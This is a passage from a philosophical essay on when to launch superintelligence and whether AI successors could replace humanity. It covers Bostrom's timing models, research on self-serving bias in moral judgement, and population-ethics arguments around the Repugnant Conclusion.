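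The required reduction in risk is small when the risk is high, but hard to achieve when the risk is already low. If the risk starts at 1 per cent, a year of research would have to remove about three quarters of it. If it starts below about 0.8 per cent, even removing all of it wouldn't make up for the deaths during that year.

The calculation also shows that Bostrom's tables assume too many deaths each year. To give everyone an average of 40 more years, he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades. His model therefore makes short delays look about three times as harmful as they are. In the first column of his table, someone who faces a 20 per cent risk at the start launches after eight months, when the risk is just under 19 per cent. But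 waiting another year would cut the risk by 1.9 points, and a cut of about 0.6 would be enough to justify the wait. People who care only about their own generation should wait longer than he suggests, though not forever, since that generation will die faster as it gets older.

Delay could be more or less harmful than I have assumed. A war or an engineered pandemic might kill people while they wait, and Bostrom worries that AI just short of superintelligence could make both more likely. But medicine might improve without superintelligence. Bostrom reckons that if people became confident that treatments would soon cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting ten years does now.

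### Young people, old people and parents

People differ widely from the average, so the next table repeats the calculation for several individuals, again starting from a 20 per cent risk. I assume a 25-year-old has a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year, in line with the range Bostrom gives for healthy people in their early twenties. The other death rates are round numbers for illustration. I also assume the parents care about each family member as much as they care about themselves.

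| Whose interests count | Assumed chance of dying this year | Fall in extinction risk that repays a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | 0.78% on average | 0.6 points |
| A healthy 25-year-old | 0.07% | Less than 0.1 points |
| An 80-year-old | 6% | 5.1 points |
| A parent and two healthy young children | 0.1% each | Less than 0.1 points |
| The same three and an 80-year-old grandmother | 0.1% each, and 6% for the grandmother | 1.3 points |
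| A parent, one healthy child and one gravely ill child | 0.1% each, and 30% for the ill child | 9 points |

Suppose a year of research cuts the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The 25-year-old should then want to wait and the 80-year-old should want to launch, even if they agree about every fact and are equally selfish. The 25-year-old loses little by waiting, because her death rate is already as low as superintelligence is supposed to make everyone's. She might still be impatient for a better life, which the calculation leaves out.

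The 25-year-old and the 80-year-old disagree much less about whether to launch at all. If she has 55 years left and he has nine, then by the 97 per cent rule she should accept a risk of up to 96 per cent and he should accept up to 99.4 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the gap is much wider, and she should accept up to 27 per cent and he up to 69 per cent.

Having children can make people more cautious or less. A parent of healthy children has good reason to wait for safer AI, but a parent whose child will probably die within a few years has a strong reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives may roughly cancel out across the population. Grandparents who would like an early launch for themselves may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may accept an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake. This could be right on average,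 but it doesn't help any particular family decide.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. One could object that the old have already had their share of life, and that years beyond about seventy add little. He answers that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. Even today, more than two thirds of the hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

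The people who control the launch may not be typical. Bostrom notes that if they are never very old or very sick, each new group may have selfish reasons to delay the launch for decades.

### The objections

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models could also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by the arithmetic behind the 97 per cent rule, it would then be worth killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is worse, because 3 per cent of humanity is 240 million people, and they could rebuild.

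Bostrom replied that he meant the rule to show only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may be different from allowing technology to continue, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The first part of this reply is fair, and his later models do accept less risk. The rest is less convincing, because launching a system that one expects to kill people is more than allowing something to happen, and a gamble doesn't become attractive just because everyone would die equally.

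Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that counting years of healthy life leaves out much of what ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that wishes for one's children favour delay but wishes for one's parents favour speed, and that AI might explain the world better than anyone does now. He agreed that people want the world to go on, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had "(lamely)" set aside.

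That is a serious omission even on a person-affecting view. If Scheffler is right about how people would react to universal infertility, extinction would frustrate a strong desire of people now alive. A commenter doubted that this desire is strong, because birth rates are falling and politicians mostly argue about the living. But someone who doesn't want to raise a third child may still be horrified at the thought of no more children being born.

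Even a fairly weak concern for the future would change Bostrom's results. Another commenter rebuilt his first timing model and assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay increases from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from nearly 19 per cent to about 6.

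The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* is much angrier. He says that if you asked people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would refuse even 1 per cent and think you were crazy for asking. He calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused about their own interests, and he won't accept that for a gamble with everyone's life. He is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people alive, but he would rather reach 65 without being killed by an AI.

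He also thinks Bostrom has given himself a "deniability clause" that lets him publish a case for moving fast and, when people object, answer that he was only exploring what follows from a person-affecting view. In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where different ethical theories each get some influence. He defended working out its consequences separately, as he had done earlier for views that give great weight to future people.

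This is a reasonable way to do philosophy. The paper states its limits early and denies supporting any particular policy. But it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count, and it ends with a slogan about what to do. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote it as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom called that plausible.

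Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring every person to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may be too much. A surgeon who thinks an operation is a good bet still has to ask the patient, and building superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion patients at once, many of whom would refuse.

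Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is true, but who decides matters more here than in most policy questions because people's interests differ so much. He expects the decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. He also notes that those who take part in a successful launch may gain an outsized share of the profit and glory. A healthy 25-year-old outside the industry would face the same chance of death without that reward, even though she could probably have waited for a later launch.

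## Evidence that interests bend moral judgement

A healthy 25-year-old who wants AI companies to wait and an executive who expects to profit from an early launch both hold opinions that suit them. It doesn't follow that they hold those opinions because they suit them, or that either of them is wrong. Defenders of humanity and people who welcome successors accuse each other of self-interest, usually without establishing both points.

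Suppose a mother is one of the judges at a school piano competition in which her son is playing, so she has an interest in the result. That interest affects her ranking if she would have placed him lower had he been someone else's child. It misleads her only if it makes her ranking less accurate. It probably does, but she might have listened to him more carefully than the other judges did and noticed something good that they missed.

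Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wish for a conclusion affects whether they reach it. It needn't be dishonest. A mother may sincerely blame nerves for her son's wrong notes and never think that the girl who played before him was nervous too.

To show that an interest bends judgement, experimenters have to assign the interest at random, give everyone the same evidence and see whether the judgements differ. Comparing parents with other judges isn't enough, because parents might also know more about music. Paying people for accuracy helps, since otherwise they may only be saying what suits them. To find out whether the interest misleads people, experimenters also need a right answer to compare the judgements with.

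### A motorcycle accident

In the best-known experiments of this kind, one person plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a road accident, and another plays the driver of the car. The economist David Autor describes the set-up in his lecture slides (Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. Each guesses how much a judge who read those pages awarded, and earns a bonus for coming within $5,000. Each also says what settlement would seem fair to a neutral third party. They then have half an hour to agree on a payment, and every five minutes without agreement costs each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees. If they don't agree in time, the driver pays the judge's award, which was $30,560.

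In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that participants playing plaintiffs guessed almost twice as much on average as those playing defendants. Roles were assigned at random, so the gap is hard to explain except by the roles themselves.

Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also less likely to settle. That might have been because stubborn people both guess optimistically and bargain hard. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues addressed this possibility in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by varying when people learned their role. One group learned it before reading the testimony, and the other only after reading the testimony and making their guesses. Both groups had the same incentives when bargaining and should have had about as many stubborn people, but only the first group could read the testimony with a side to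 defend. The first group settled less often. The researchers had expected this because they thought it easier to interpret evidence in one's own favour than to revise a fair estimate after making it.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, and people who knew their role before reading again settled less often. The difference seemed to come entirely from how they weighed the legal arguments. But it was much smaller than in the original study, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well different hypotheses fit the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. That seems generous, since chance also often produces a small effect in the expected direction. The doubt is mainly about how often biased reading prevents a settlement, which is separate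 from the finding that plaintiffs and defendants guess differently.

Babcock and colleagues also found a way to narrow the gap between the two sides' guesses of the judge's award. They had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the same case for marks in a course. In 23 of the pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. In the other pairs, the plaintiff's guess was higher than the defendant's by $21,783 on average, about 70 per cent of what the judge awarded, and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. In the pairs that listed weaknesses, the average gap was $4,676 and only 4 per cent failed to settle. Some of these students may have adjusted their guesses only because the instructions also warned that awards often turn out worse than people expect.

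Earlier work by two of the same researchers found that telling people about the bias, without asking them to list anything, had no effect. People who were told about it expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Readers who learn about bias in the argument over successors may well react the same way.

### Moved, but not clearly misled

In the accident experiment, people's guesses could be checked against a judge's award. An older experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues describe, had no such benchmark. Participants heard that one person had worked seven hours at a task and been paid $25, while another had worked ten hours, and said how much the second person should be paid. Those who imagined they had worked ten hours said $35.24 on average, and those who imagined they had worked seven said $30.29.

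At the first worker's hourly rate, ten hours would earn $35.71, so the people who had worked longer asked for roughly equal hourly pay. Equal pay per person would be $25, and $30.29 is almost halfway between the two figures. The gap of about $5 between the two groups' answers shows that interest influenced some of them, but not whose judgement it distorted. That depends on whether fairness means paying by the hour, paying each person the same or some compromise. People also disagree about the standard for comparing a human galaxy with an AI galaxy, and that comparison is harder because they can't observe either outcome.

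There is some reason to expect interests to have more influence when a question is complicated. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) studied simulated labour disputes and found that negotiators' ideas of a fair deal favoured their own side. Giving them more background information increased this bias, and the size of the bias predicted how long strikes lasted. The question of what successors would feel and value also leaves a lot of room for interpretation, so interests may bias people's answers to it too.

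People's moral judgement may be biased even when they have no stake of their own. Stark and Milyavsky, who study bias in legal negotiation, note earlier findings that lawyers and law students tend to make self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client. If taking a side is enough to cause this bias, a person could argue badly for humanity or for successors out of loyalty to that side, without expecting to gain anything.

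Interests can also affect which comparisons seem natural. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which negotiators on each side tended to favour comparisons with districts that helped their case. Autor points out that the study wasn't an experiment and the answers may have been strategic. But something similar could easily happen when one person compares AIs to children and another compares them to an automated PepsiCo.

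These studies concern how people judge their own claims, but the psychologists Konrad Bocian and Bogdan Wojciszke studied how people judge someone else's conduct. In three experiments published in 2014, participants saw another person cheat or break a rule, and judged the act more leniently when they themselves gained from it, seemingly because they liked the person more. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI every day, or earns a living from it, might judge it leniently in the same way, though small gains in a laboratory are very different from human extinction.

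Outside the laboratory, it is less clear how much interests affect people's opinions. The political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed survey research around 1990 and concluded that material self-interest usually has little effect on political attitudes, except where the stakes are large and obvious, as with some taxes. Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban later replied that this conclusion depends on a narrow definition of self-interest. They also objected to statistical controls for ideology, because if people choose an ideology that serves their interests, controlling for it hides part of self-interest's effect.

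Both sides of that argument are relevant to successors. AI might kill a person or save their life, so the personal stakes are enormous but not at all obvious. On Sears and Funk's view, self-interest might therefore have little effect on judgement. The effect could be larger under a broader definition of self-interest, which can include family and way of life. But a broader definition also makes the charge of self-interest easier to prove and less damaging, because almost any strong preference serves somebody's interests in a broad enough sense.

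### How bad people think extinction would be

Surveys of attitudes to human extinction offer some indirect evidence. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78 per cent of 183 Americans called extinction bad. Other studies in the paper asked people to compare three outcomes, adapted from a thought experiment by Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. People who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or between the last two. Choosing the second difference means judging extinction "uniquely bad", because that difference involves fewer deaths and can be greater only if something besides the number of deaths matters.

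The researchers asked other groups about altered versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras, and in another, the catastrophes made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as a utopia. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, out of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

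| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survivors would reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one for sterility in America. Oxford students gave similar answers, with 37 per cent finding extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 77 per cent in the utopian one.

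Self-interest could explain the first row, but so could equal concern for everybody now alive. Most people found the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one greater than the difference between the smaller and the larger. Someone who cares only about their own survival should agree, because the first step adds 80 percentage points to their risk of dying and the second adds 20. Someone who cares equally about everybody now alive should agree too, because the first step kills four times as many people. Schubert and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They think people feel strongly for the victims and don't think much about the long term.

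The zebra version removes the threat to the respondent and their family, and the share who find extinction uniquely bad goes up. But most people also feel less for a dead zebra than for a dead human, and probably expect less of zebra civilisation, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from removing self-interest.

If people's fear for themselves affects the answers in the first row, it makes extinction look *less* special, because it draws attention to the deaths and away from everything that would never happen afterwards. Critics suspect the opposite, that this fear makes people exaggerate how much the world would lose if humanity ended. The basic version also gives little support to Barnett's guess that many people value the species for its own sake. Only about one person in five treated the loss of the species, or of its future, as worse than the deaths of 80 per cent of humanity.

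The utopian version shows that many people change their minds when they think about what the future might contain. In the first study, too, people who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse (correlation 0.51). This seems to reflect concern for how well future lives go more than fear of death. But the description of the utopia also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some respondents may have had that loss in mind.

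In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report newer surveys they ran between 2022 and 2024. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent of people said it would be bad if humans went extinct within the next hundred years, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. It would be odd for people who fear for their lives to answer "good" or "neither", unless they imagined extinction happening after their own deaths.

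The Americans gave the highest ratings to three reasons for thinking extinction bad: the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. None of these reasons is specifically about the respondent. On average, respondents thought even a painless extinction would be bad, but someone who fears dying has a self-interested reason to object to that too.

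However, people's stated reasons may not be what moves them. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Half had first considered a threat to a city of a million people, which lowered their median answer to 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the rest. Yet they gave no more priority to preventing extinction over healthcare, education and other problems than the rest did. Their priorities evidently didn't depend much on the threshold they had just given.

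The wording of a question also matters a lot. In one sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another sample ranked it against seven other problems, it came sixth on average, behind law and order but ahead of transport.

Neither set of surveys isolates the effect of self-interest on how people judge human and successor futures. Both ask about extinction without mentioning successors, so people who would welcome conscious AIs continuing after us can give the same answer as people who would object to it. The surveys also don't vary what respondents personally stand to lose while keeping the outcome the same.

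### How to isolate the interest

A better experiment would describe a conscious AI civilisation that replaces humanity but preserves a thousand people by uploading their minds. Half the participants would read that they are among the thousand, and the other half that a stranger has their place. Everything else about the future would be identical. If the first half rated the future more highly, their interest in surviving would have influenced their judgement. Giving the place to the participant's daughter instead would test family interest in the same way. Experiments that don't tell people which position they will occupy use a related method.

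Changing the date of the replacement is simpler but less informative. People may well object less to replacement in 2600 than in 2035, but the later date protects everyone else alive today as well as them. They could also care less simply because 2600 is far away.

Comparisons between existing groups are weaker evidence still. If parents turned out to be more hostile to successors than childless people, having children might have changed their minds, or people who already cared about humanity's future might be more likely to have children. Asking the same people before and after the birth of their first child would help separate these explanations. Comparisons by age have a similar problem. Selfish 80-year-olds should favour an early launch more than selfish 25-year-olds, because they are less likely to survive a delay. But the two groups also grew up with very different technology, and that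 alone might explain opposition among the old.

In the surveys of extinction, 24 of 28 people who considered existential risk the most important cause found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version, compared with about a fifth of the public. Their careers or reputations may depend on extinction being uniquely bad, so a critic could say that the interest produced the belief. Schubert and colleagues think the belief probably helps motivate people to work on existential risk, which is at least as plausible. AI workers are a tempting group to study, but the same two explanations would be available if a survey found that AI engineers were unusually relaxed about replacement.

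### Fear of death and loyalty to kin

Defenders of humanity nearly all have lives to lose, and fear of death is a strong motive. But that fear can also make an old or ill person want powerful AI sooner, and it doesn't easily explain why anyone would object to humanity dwindling comfortably over five centuries.

The sterility version is a partial check on this, because nobody dies in it. Over 80 per cent of the British respondents and over 90 per cent of the Americans still ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and universal sterility as the worst. This fits Scheffler's conjecture about the infertile world, though ranking an outcome last doesn't show how much anyone minds it. Some respondents will have been thinking about the children or grandchildren they wanted.

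Loyalty to kin is therefore a more likely explanation than fear of death for why people object to a peaceful end. But if that loyalty follows actual family ties, it should fade with distance, because after ten generations the people it concerns are strangers. A parent's feeling might persist when the facts no longer support it, as people flinch at a film of a falling rock, and this would distort the parent's judgement. Anyone who claims this still has to show that the feeling came from family loyalty and not from a view about humanity, even though both would produce the same discomfort.

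Whether loyalty leads to error also depends on what the loyal person claims. If a father says that the human galaxy would contain more happiness, his love for his daughter may have distorted his prediction. If he says only that he wants her descendants to live there, he is reporting a desire, and he can be wrong about that only in unusual ways. Experiments on bias cannot settle whether he is entitled to act on that desire, because that is a moral question.

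### Successionism as relief

Jan Kulveit, the AI safety researcher who criticised Bostrom's way of counting years of life, makes the opposite charge in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argues that successionism, the idea that AI should replace us, might spread whether or not it is true. He says that thinking about AI causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, and that people adopt ideas that relieve it.

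He describes five sources of discomfort. People who build AI know the arguments that it might be catastrophic, but want to see themselves as good. It is sad to think that human abilities and achievements will become obsolete, and dreadful to think that the future might contain nothing of value. People want to be on the winning side of history. They grew up being taught that technology makes life better, which conflicts with warnings that this technology could kill them.

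An idea would relieve most of this if it implied that AI developers are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Kulveit thinks people can assemble such an idea from existing material. Remarks about human cruelty and stupidity make our replacement seem less of a loss. Comparisons with racism make a preference for humans look like bigotry, and talk of "mind children" makes the machines seem like our heirs. Claims about the direction of history make resistance look pointless. Some writers also admire strength, an attitude he traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists.

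The account predicts that the pressure will be greatest among people close to the development of advanced AI, and will grow as it gets nearer. This prediction is testable, but the essay reports no measurements. To support it, researchers would have to show that people who feel more distress are more likely to become successionists, and preferably that they feel better afterwards. Showing that successionism is common in AI companies wouldn't be enough, because those companies attract people who already like the idea.

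Critics of the essay objected that some successionists may never have felt any distress, because they always assumed that technology would turn out well. They also argued that the same sort of story fits people who fear AI. Believing in a coming catastrophe can make people feel that they know a terrible secret that others are too foolish to grasp. Believing that the catastrophe is nearly certain may also comfort them, since nobody could blame them for failing to prevent it. If such stories were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit most beliefs on every side.

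Kulveit replied that he doesn't explain all beliefs this way. He said the rule that drivers stop at red lights spreads because it is useful, whereas successionism doesn't help anybody predict events or coordinate with others. He added that hardly any philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he discusses, and that people can invent impressive arguments for almost anything in moral philosophy. He therefore doubts that good reasoning explains much of successionism's spread.

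This is a fair reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't establish that relief from distress is the cause. Few philosophers have examined the question closely, and one who did, Shiller, argued for replacement from premises anyone can inspect. Kulveit has a good objection to the reasoning itself, which holds regardless of why anyone finds the conclusion attractive. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some handover might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that whatever handover we get by default would be good. Shiller's argument, for example, assumes careful designers and a gradual, voluntary process, so it gives little support to someone racing to build a system they don't understand.

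Kulveit hopes that knowing about the pressure will partly protect people from it, but the accident experiments suggest that it won't help much. Asking successionists to write down the weaknesses in the case for successors might help more, as might asking Kulveit's allies to do the same with the case for humans.

### Careers, money and longer lives

The more ordinary charge is that people welcome successors because they profit from building AI, but profit gives them a direct reason only to want AI to succeed, not to want it to replace humans. An engineer with shares in an AI company gains if the company does well, but the shares are worthless to her if its product kills her. Money could lead her to successionism only indirectly, by making her want to keep a job that would otherwise trouble her conscience. She could ease her conscience just as well by deciding that the risk is small, or that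 it is better for responsible people to build the technology first. Kulveit mentions both of these beliefs and says successionism is a less common response.

Reputation may motivate some people more than money does. A speaker can look unusually brave and far-sighted by telling an audience to think about the cosmos while everyone else worries about the human species, and someone who defends humanity against a powerful industry can look brave too.

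The hope of a longer life creates a more direct interest, at least for people who, like Moravec, hope to become digital minds themselves. But most people who hope that AI will cure ageing want to remain human and alive. This gives them an interest in AI that looks after humans, and a reason to oppose successionism rather than secretly favour it.

### When an explanation undermines a belief

Explaining why a belief is appealing doesn't show that it is false. If a patient finds a lump and quickly persuades herself that it is harmless, her wish to be healthy explains the belief, but the lump may well be harmless, and a biopsy will show whether it is. Similarly, someone could accept everything Kulveit says about the appeal of successionism and still think that a civilisation of happy AIs would be better than ours.

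Self-interest can reduce how much we learn from the fact that people hold a view. Imagine that one AI engineer, picked at random, says replacement would be fine. If 60 per cent of engineers would say so whether or not it was true, because believing it makes their work easier to live with, we learn nothing from her opinion. If 60 per cent would say so when it was true and 40 per cent when it was false, her opinion multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5. In both cases, her self-interest doesn't change how good her arguments are.

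A charge of bias weakens an unargued intuition more than it weakens an argument. A reader who suspects Shiller's motives can ignore them and check his premises. Somebody who says "I just think the human future is better" gives no premises to check, so the statement carries weight only to the extent that the person is a good judge of such things. The same is true of somebody who just feels that it would be beautiful for intelligence to leave biology behind.

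A charge of bias needs three things: a known cause, such as a stake in the outcome, that could produce the judgement; evidence that this cause is at work, ideally that the judgement changes when the stake does; and some reason to think the cause leads people away from the truth. Babcock and colleagues define a bias as a systematic departure from a normative rule, so anyone who alleges a bias should be able to say which rule has been broken. Evolutionary debunking arguments are a wider charge of the same kind, in which the cause is natural selection rather than a present stake.

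| Suspected bias | Known cause | Evidence that it operates here | Reason it would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a side in the accident case | A role that chance assigned | Strong, since plaintiffs and defendants guess differently | The judge's award shows how far off the guesses are |
| Fear of death in defenders of humanity | Nearly everyone has it | Weak, since most people also rank universal sterility worst | It would make any deadly future look bad, whatever came afterwards |
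| Loyalty to kin in defenders of humanity | Most people have it | Unclear, since concern for humanity predicts the same answers | It could distort a claim about impartial value, but not a wish for one's family |
| Relief from distress in those who welcome successors | Plausible for people who build AI | Kulveit gives an argument but no measurements | It would make replacement comforting even if the AIs felt nothing |
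| Hope of becoming a digital mind | Clear in a few individuals | Their statements show the interest, not that it changed their judgement | It would make them want digital minds to be conscious |

People can apply part of the test to themselves by imagining that their stake is different. Someone who hopes to be uploaded can ask whether they would be just as sure that digital minds are conscious if a stranger were uploaded instead. A parent who prefers the human galaxy can ask whether they would still prefer it if their own family line had died out and other people's descendants lived there. Their answers will be less reliable than an experiment's, since people in the accident studies were poor at spotting their own bias. But if their answer changes, they have good reason to hold the original judgement less firmly.

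## Self-interest in comparing possible future populations

Someone with nothing to gain from a future can still judge it selfishly, by imagining that they live there. If you ask a friend whether Florence or Norwich was the better city in 1450, she will probably wonder which she would rather have lived in. She has no stake in the answer, but she will have judged the cities by how happy she would have been there, and she may well have imagined herself in a rich family like the Medici. People comparing populations in the far future can easily make the same mistake, because they won't belong to either one and it is hard to feel much about a trillion strangers.

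### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). To illustrate with numbers, suppose world A contains ten billion people with excellent lives, each with a lifetime welfare of 100, and world Z contains two trillion people with lives barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. Total welfare is one trillion in A and two trillion in Z, so a total utilitarian must judge Z better. Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the general claim that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

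This matters for successors because, by Bostrom's estimates, a star with room for 10¹⁰ people could run 10²⁵ simulated minds instead. Each mind would need only a million-billionth of a person's welfare for the totals to match. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion has a reason unrelated to species to prefer a galaxy of humans to a galaxy of such minds.

Total utilitarianism isn't the only route to the conclusion. The philosopher Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gets there by comparing three worlds:

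- A has one million people at a welfare of 100.
- A+ has the same million people at 101, plus 99 million others at 1.
- Z has the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3.

A+ seems better than A because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+ because total welfare rises from 200 million to 300 million and everyone is equally well off. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

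Huemer supports the first step with the principle that one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer the first for their own sake. This is a respectable use of self-interest because the interests belong to the inhabitants, not to whoever is judging. The second step is hard to reject without saying that equality makes things worse. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, instead deny that if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

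Judging worlds by their average welfare avoids the conclusion but has its own nasty consequence. Adding one miserable person to a very happy world can count as better than adding many slightly happy people, because the larger group can lower the average more.

### Four suspected mistakes

Huemer thinks the feeling that A is better than Z is a mistake, and he suggests four causes, one of which he calls the egoistic bias. People imagine living in each world and notice that they would much rather be ecstatic in A than barely content in Z. That preference doesn't depend on how many people each world contains, although Z has 200 people for every one in A in the version where A has ten billion excellent lives. Huemer argues that people who disagree about whether numbers matter can't settle the question with a way of judging that ignores numbers, but he doesn't claim that this proves Z better.

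The same bias could easily affect the comparison with successors. Most people can imagine being a settler on a distant planet, but few can imagine being one of 10²⁵ programs, so people may prefer the human future before considering anyone's welfare. Those who hope to upload their minds may find digital life easier to imagine and make the opposite mistake.

The other three suspected errors have nothing to do with self-interest. People can't really imagine large numbers, so a billion years of pleasure sounds hardly more attractive than a million. They also misjudge how small amounts add up. Huemer says that if you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, most people would guess the result was under a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles. Finally, it is hard to tell a life slightly worth living from one slightly worse than nothing.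 A reader who pictures endless drudgery may have imagined a world of people with a welfare of −1, and is right to recoil from that.

Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher who also accepts the conclusion, has argued that even privileged people in rich countries mostly have lives only just worth living. If so, Z would look more like a suburb than a slum. Huemer notes that some people find this much more plausible than others do. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), Tännsjö argues that the intuition counts against total views only if every instance of the conclusion seems repugnant, and that some don't. This requirement seems too strict, because a total view implies every instance, so one clearly false instance would refute it.

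To correct for the egoistic bias, Tännsjö proposes that people compare the certainty of living in Z with a small chance of living in A and a large chance of ceasing to exist, instead of asking whether they would rather live in A or Z. In Huemer's example, the choice is between a guaranteed life at a welfare level of 3 and a 1 per cent chance of a life at 100. The expected welfare is 3 for the guarantee and 1 for the gamble, so Z now looks more attractive.

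This makes population size count again, but it may replace one selfish distortion with another. Someone who chooses Z in Tännsjö's version might do so only because they are afraid to die, a fear that people who are never born do not have.

### Judging without an imagined self

People can object to Z without imagining that they live in it. Parfit objected that Z has lost the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, and that no quantity of lesser pleasures makes up for losing them. Huemer replies that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, somebody else is only slightly worse than Haydn, and so on down to Enya, so it is hard to see which step could involve a loss that lesser pleasures can't make up for. This is a good objection to Parfit's theory, but it doesn't show that he was judging Z by what he himself would lose.

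Mogensen (2022) defends intuitions about large numbers against Huemer and others. He reviews the evidence usually cited against these intuitions, including the finding that single victims move people more than groups do, and argues that it doesn't justify distrusting people's intuitions about cases like A and Z.

Survey experiments give some idea of how much imagining oneself in a population affects these comparisons. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 789 Americans chose which of two civilisations should come into existence. Both would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources, and everyone in both would be equally happy or equally unhappy, but one civilisation would be ten times larger. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (strong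 preference for the smaller civilisation) through 4 (no preference) to 7 (strong preference for the larger).

| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| All unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

If participants had considered only how happy they themselves would be in each civilisation, every answer should have been 4. But the answers in the top row still look somewhat like preferences about where to live. A town of a thousand may seem lonely and a civilisation of ten billion crowded, and several participants mentioned crowding even though the instructions ruled out overpopulation. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million, roughly that of a large city. The bottom row is harder to explain as a preference about where to live, because an unhappy person gains little if fewer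 other people are unhappy, so participants seem to have cared about the others.

Another experiment held total happiness constant. Participants chose between 4,000 people at a happiness of 60 and 6,000 people at 40, both of which total 240,000. They clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation, with an average answer of 2.35, and the preference was about as strong when the populations were in the billions. Only about a third calculated the totals correctly, but they showed the same pattern. Either an egoistic bias or a sincere belief that average happiness matters would lead to this result, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

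Caviola and colleagues then varied both total and average happiness. Participants compared 1,000 people at happiness level 100 with a larger, less happy population. A rating of 7 now meant that the larger population was definitely better. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think hard.

| Larger population | Total compared with the smaller one | Gut reaction | After reflection |
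|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
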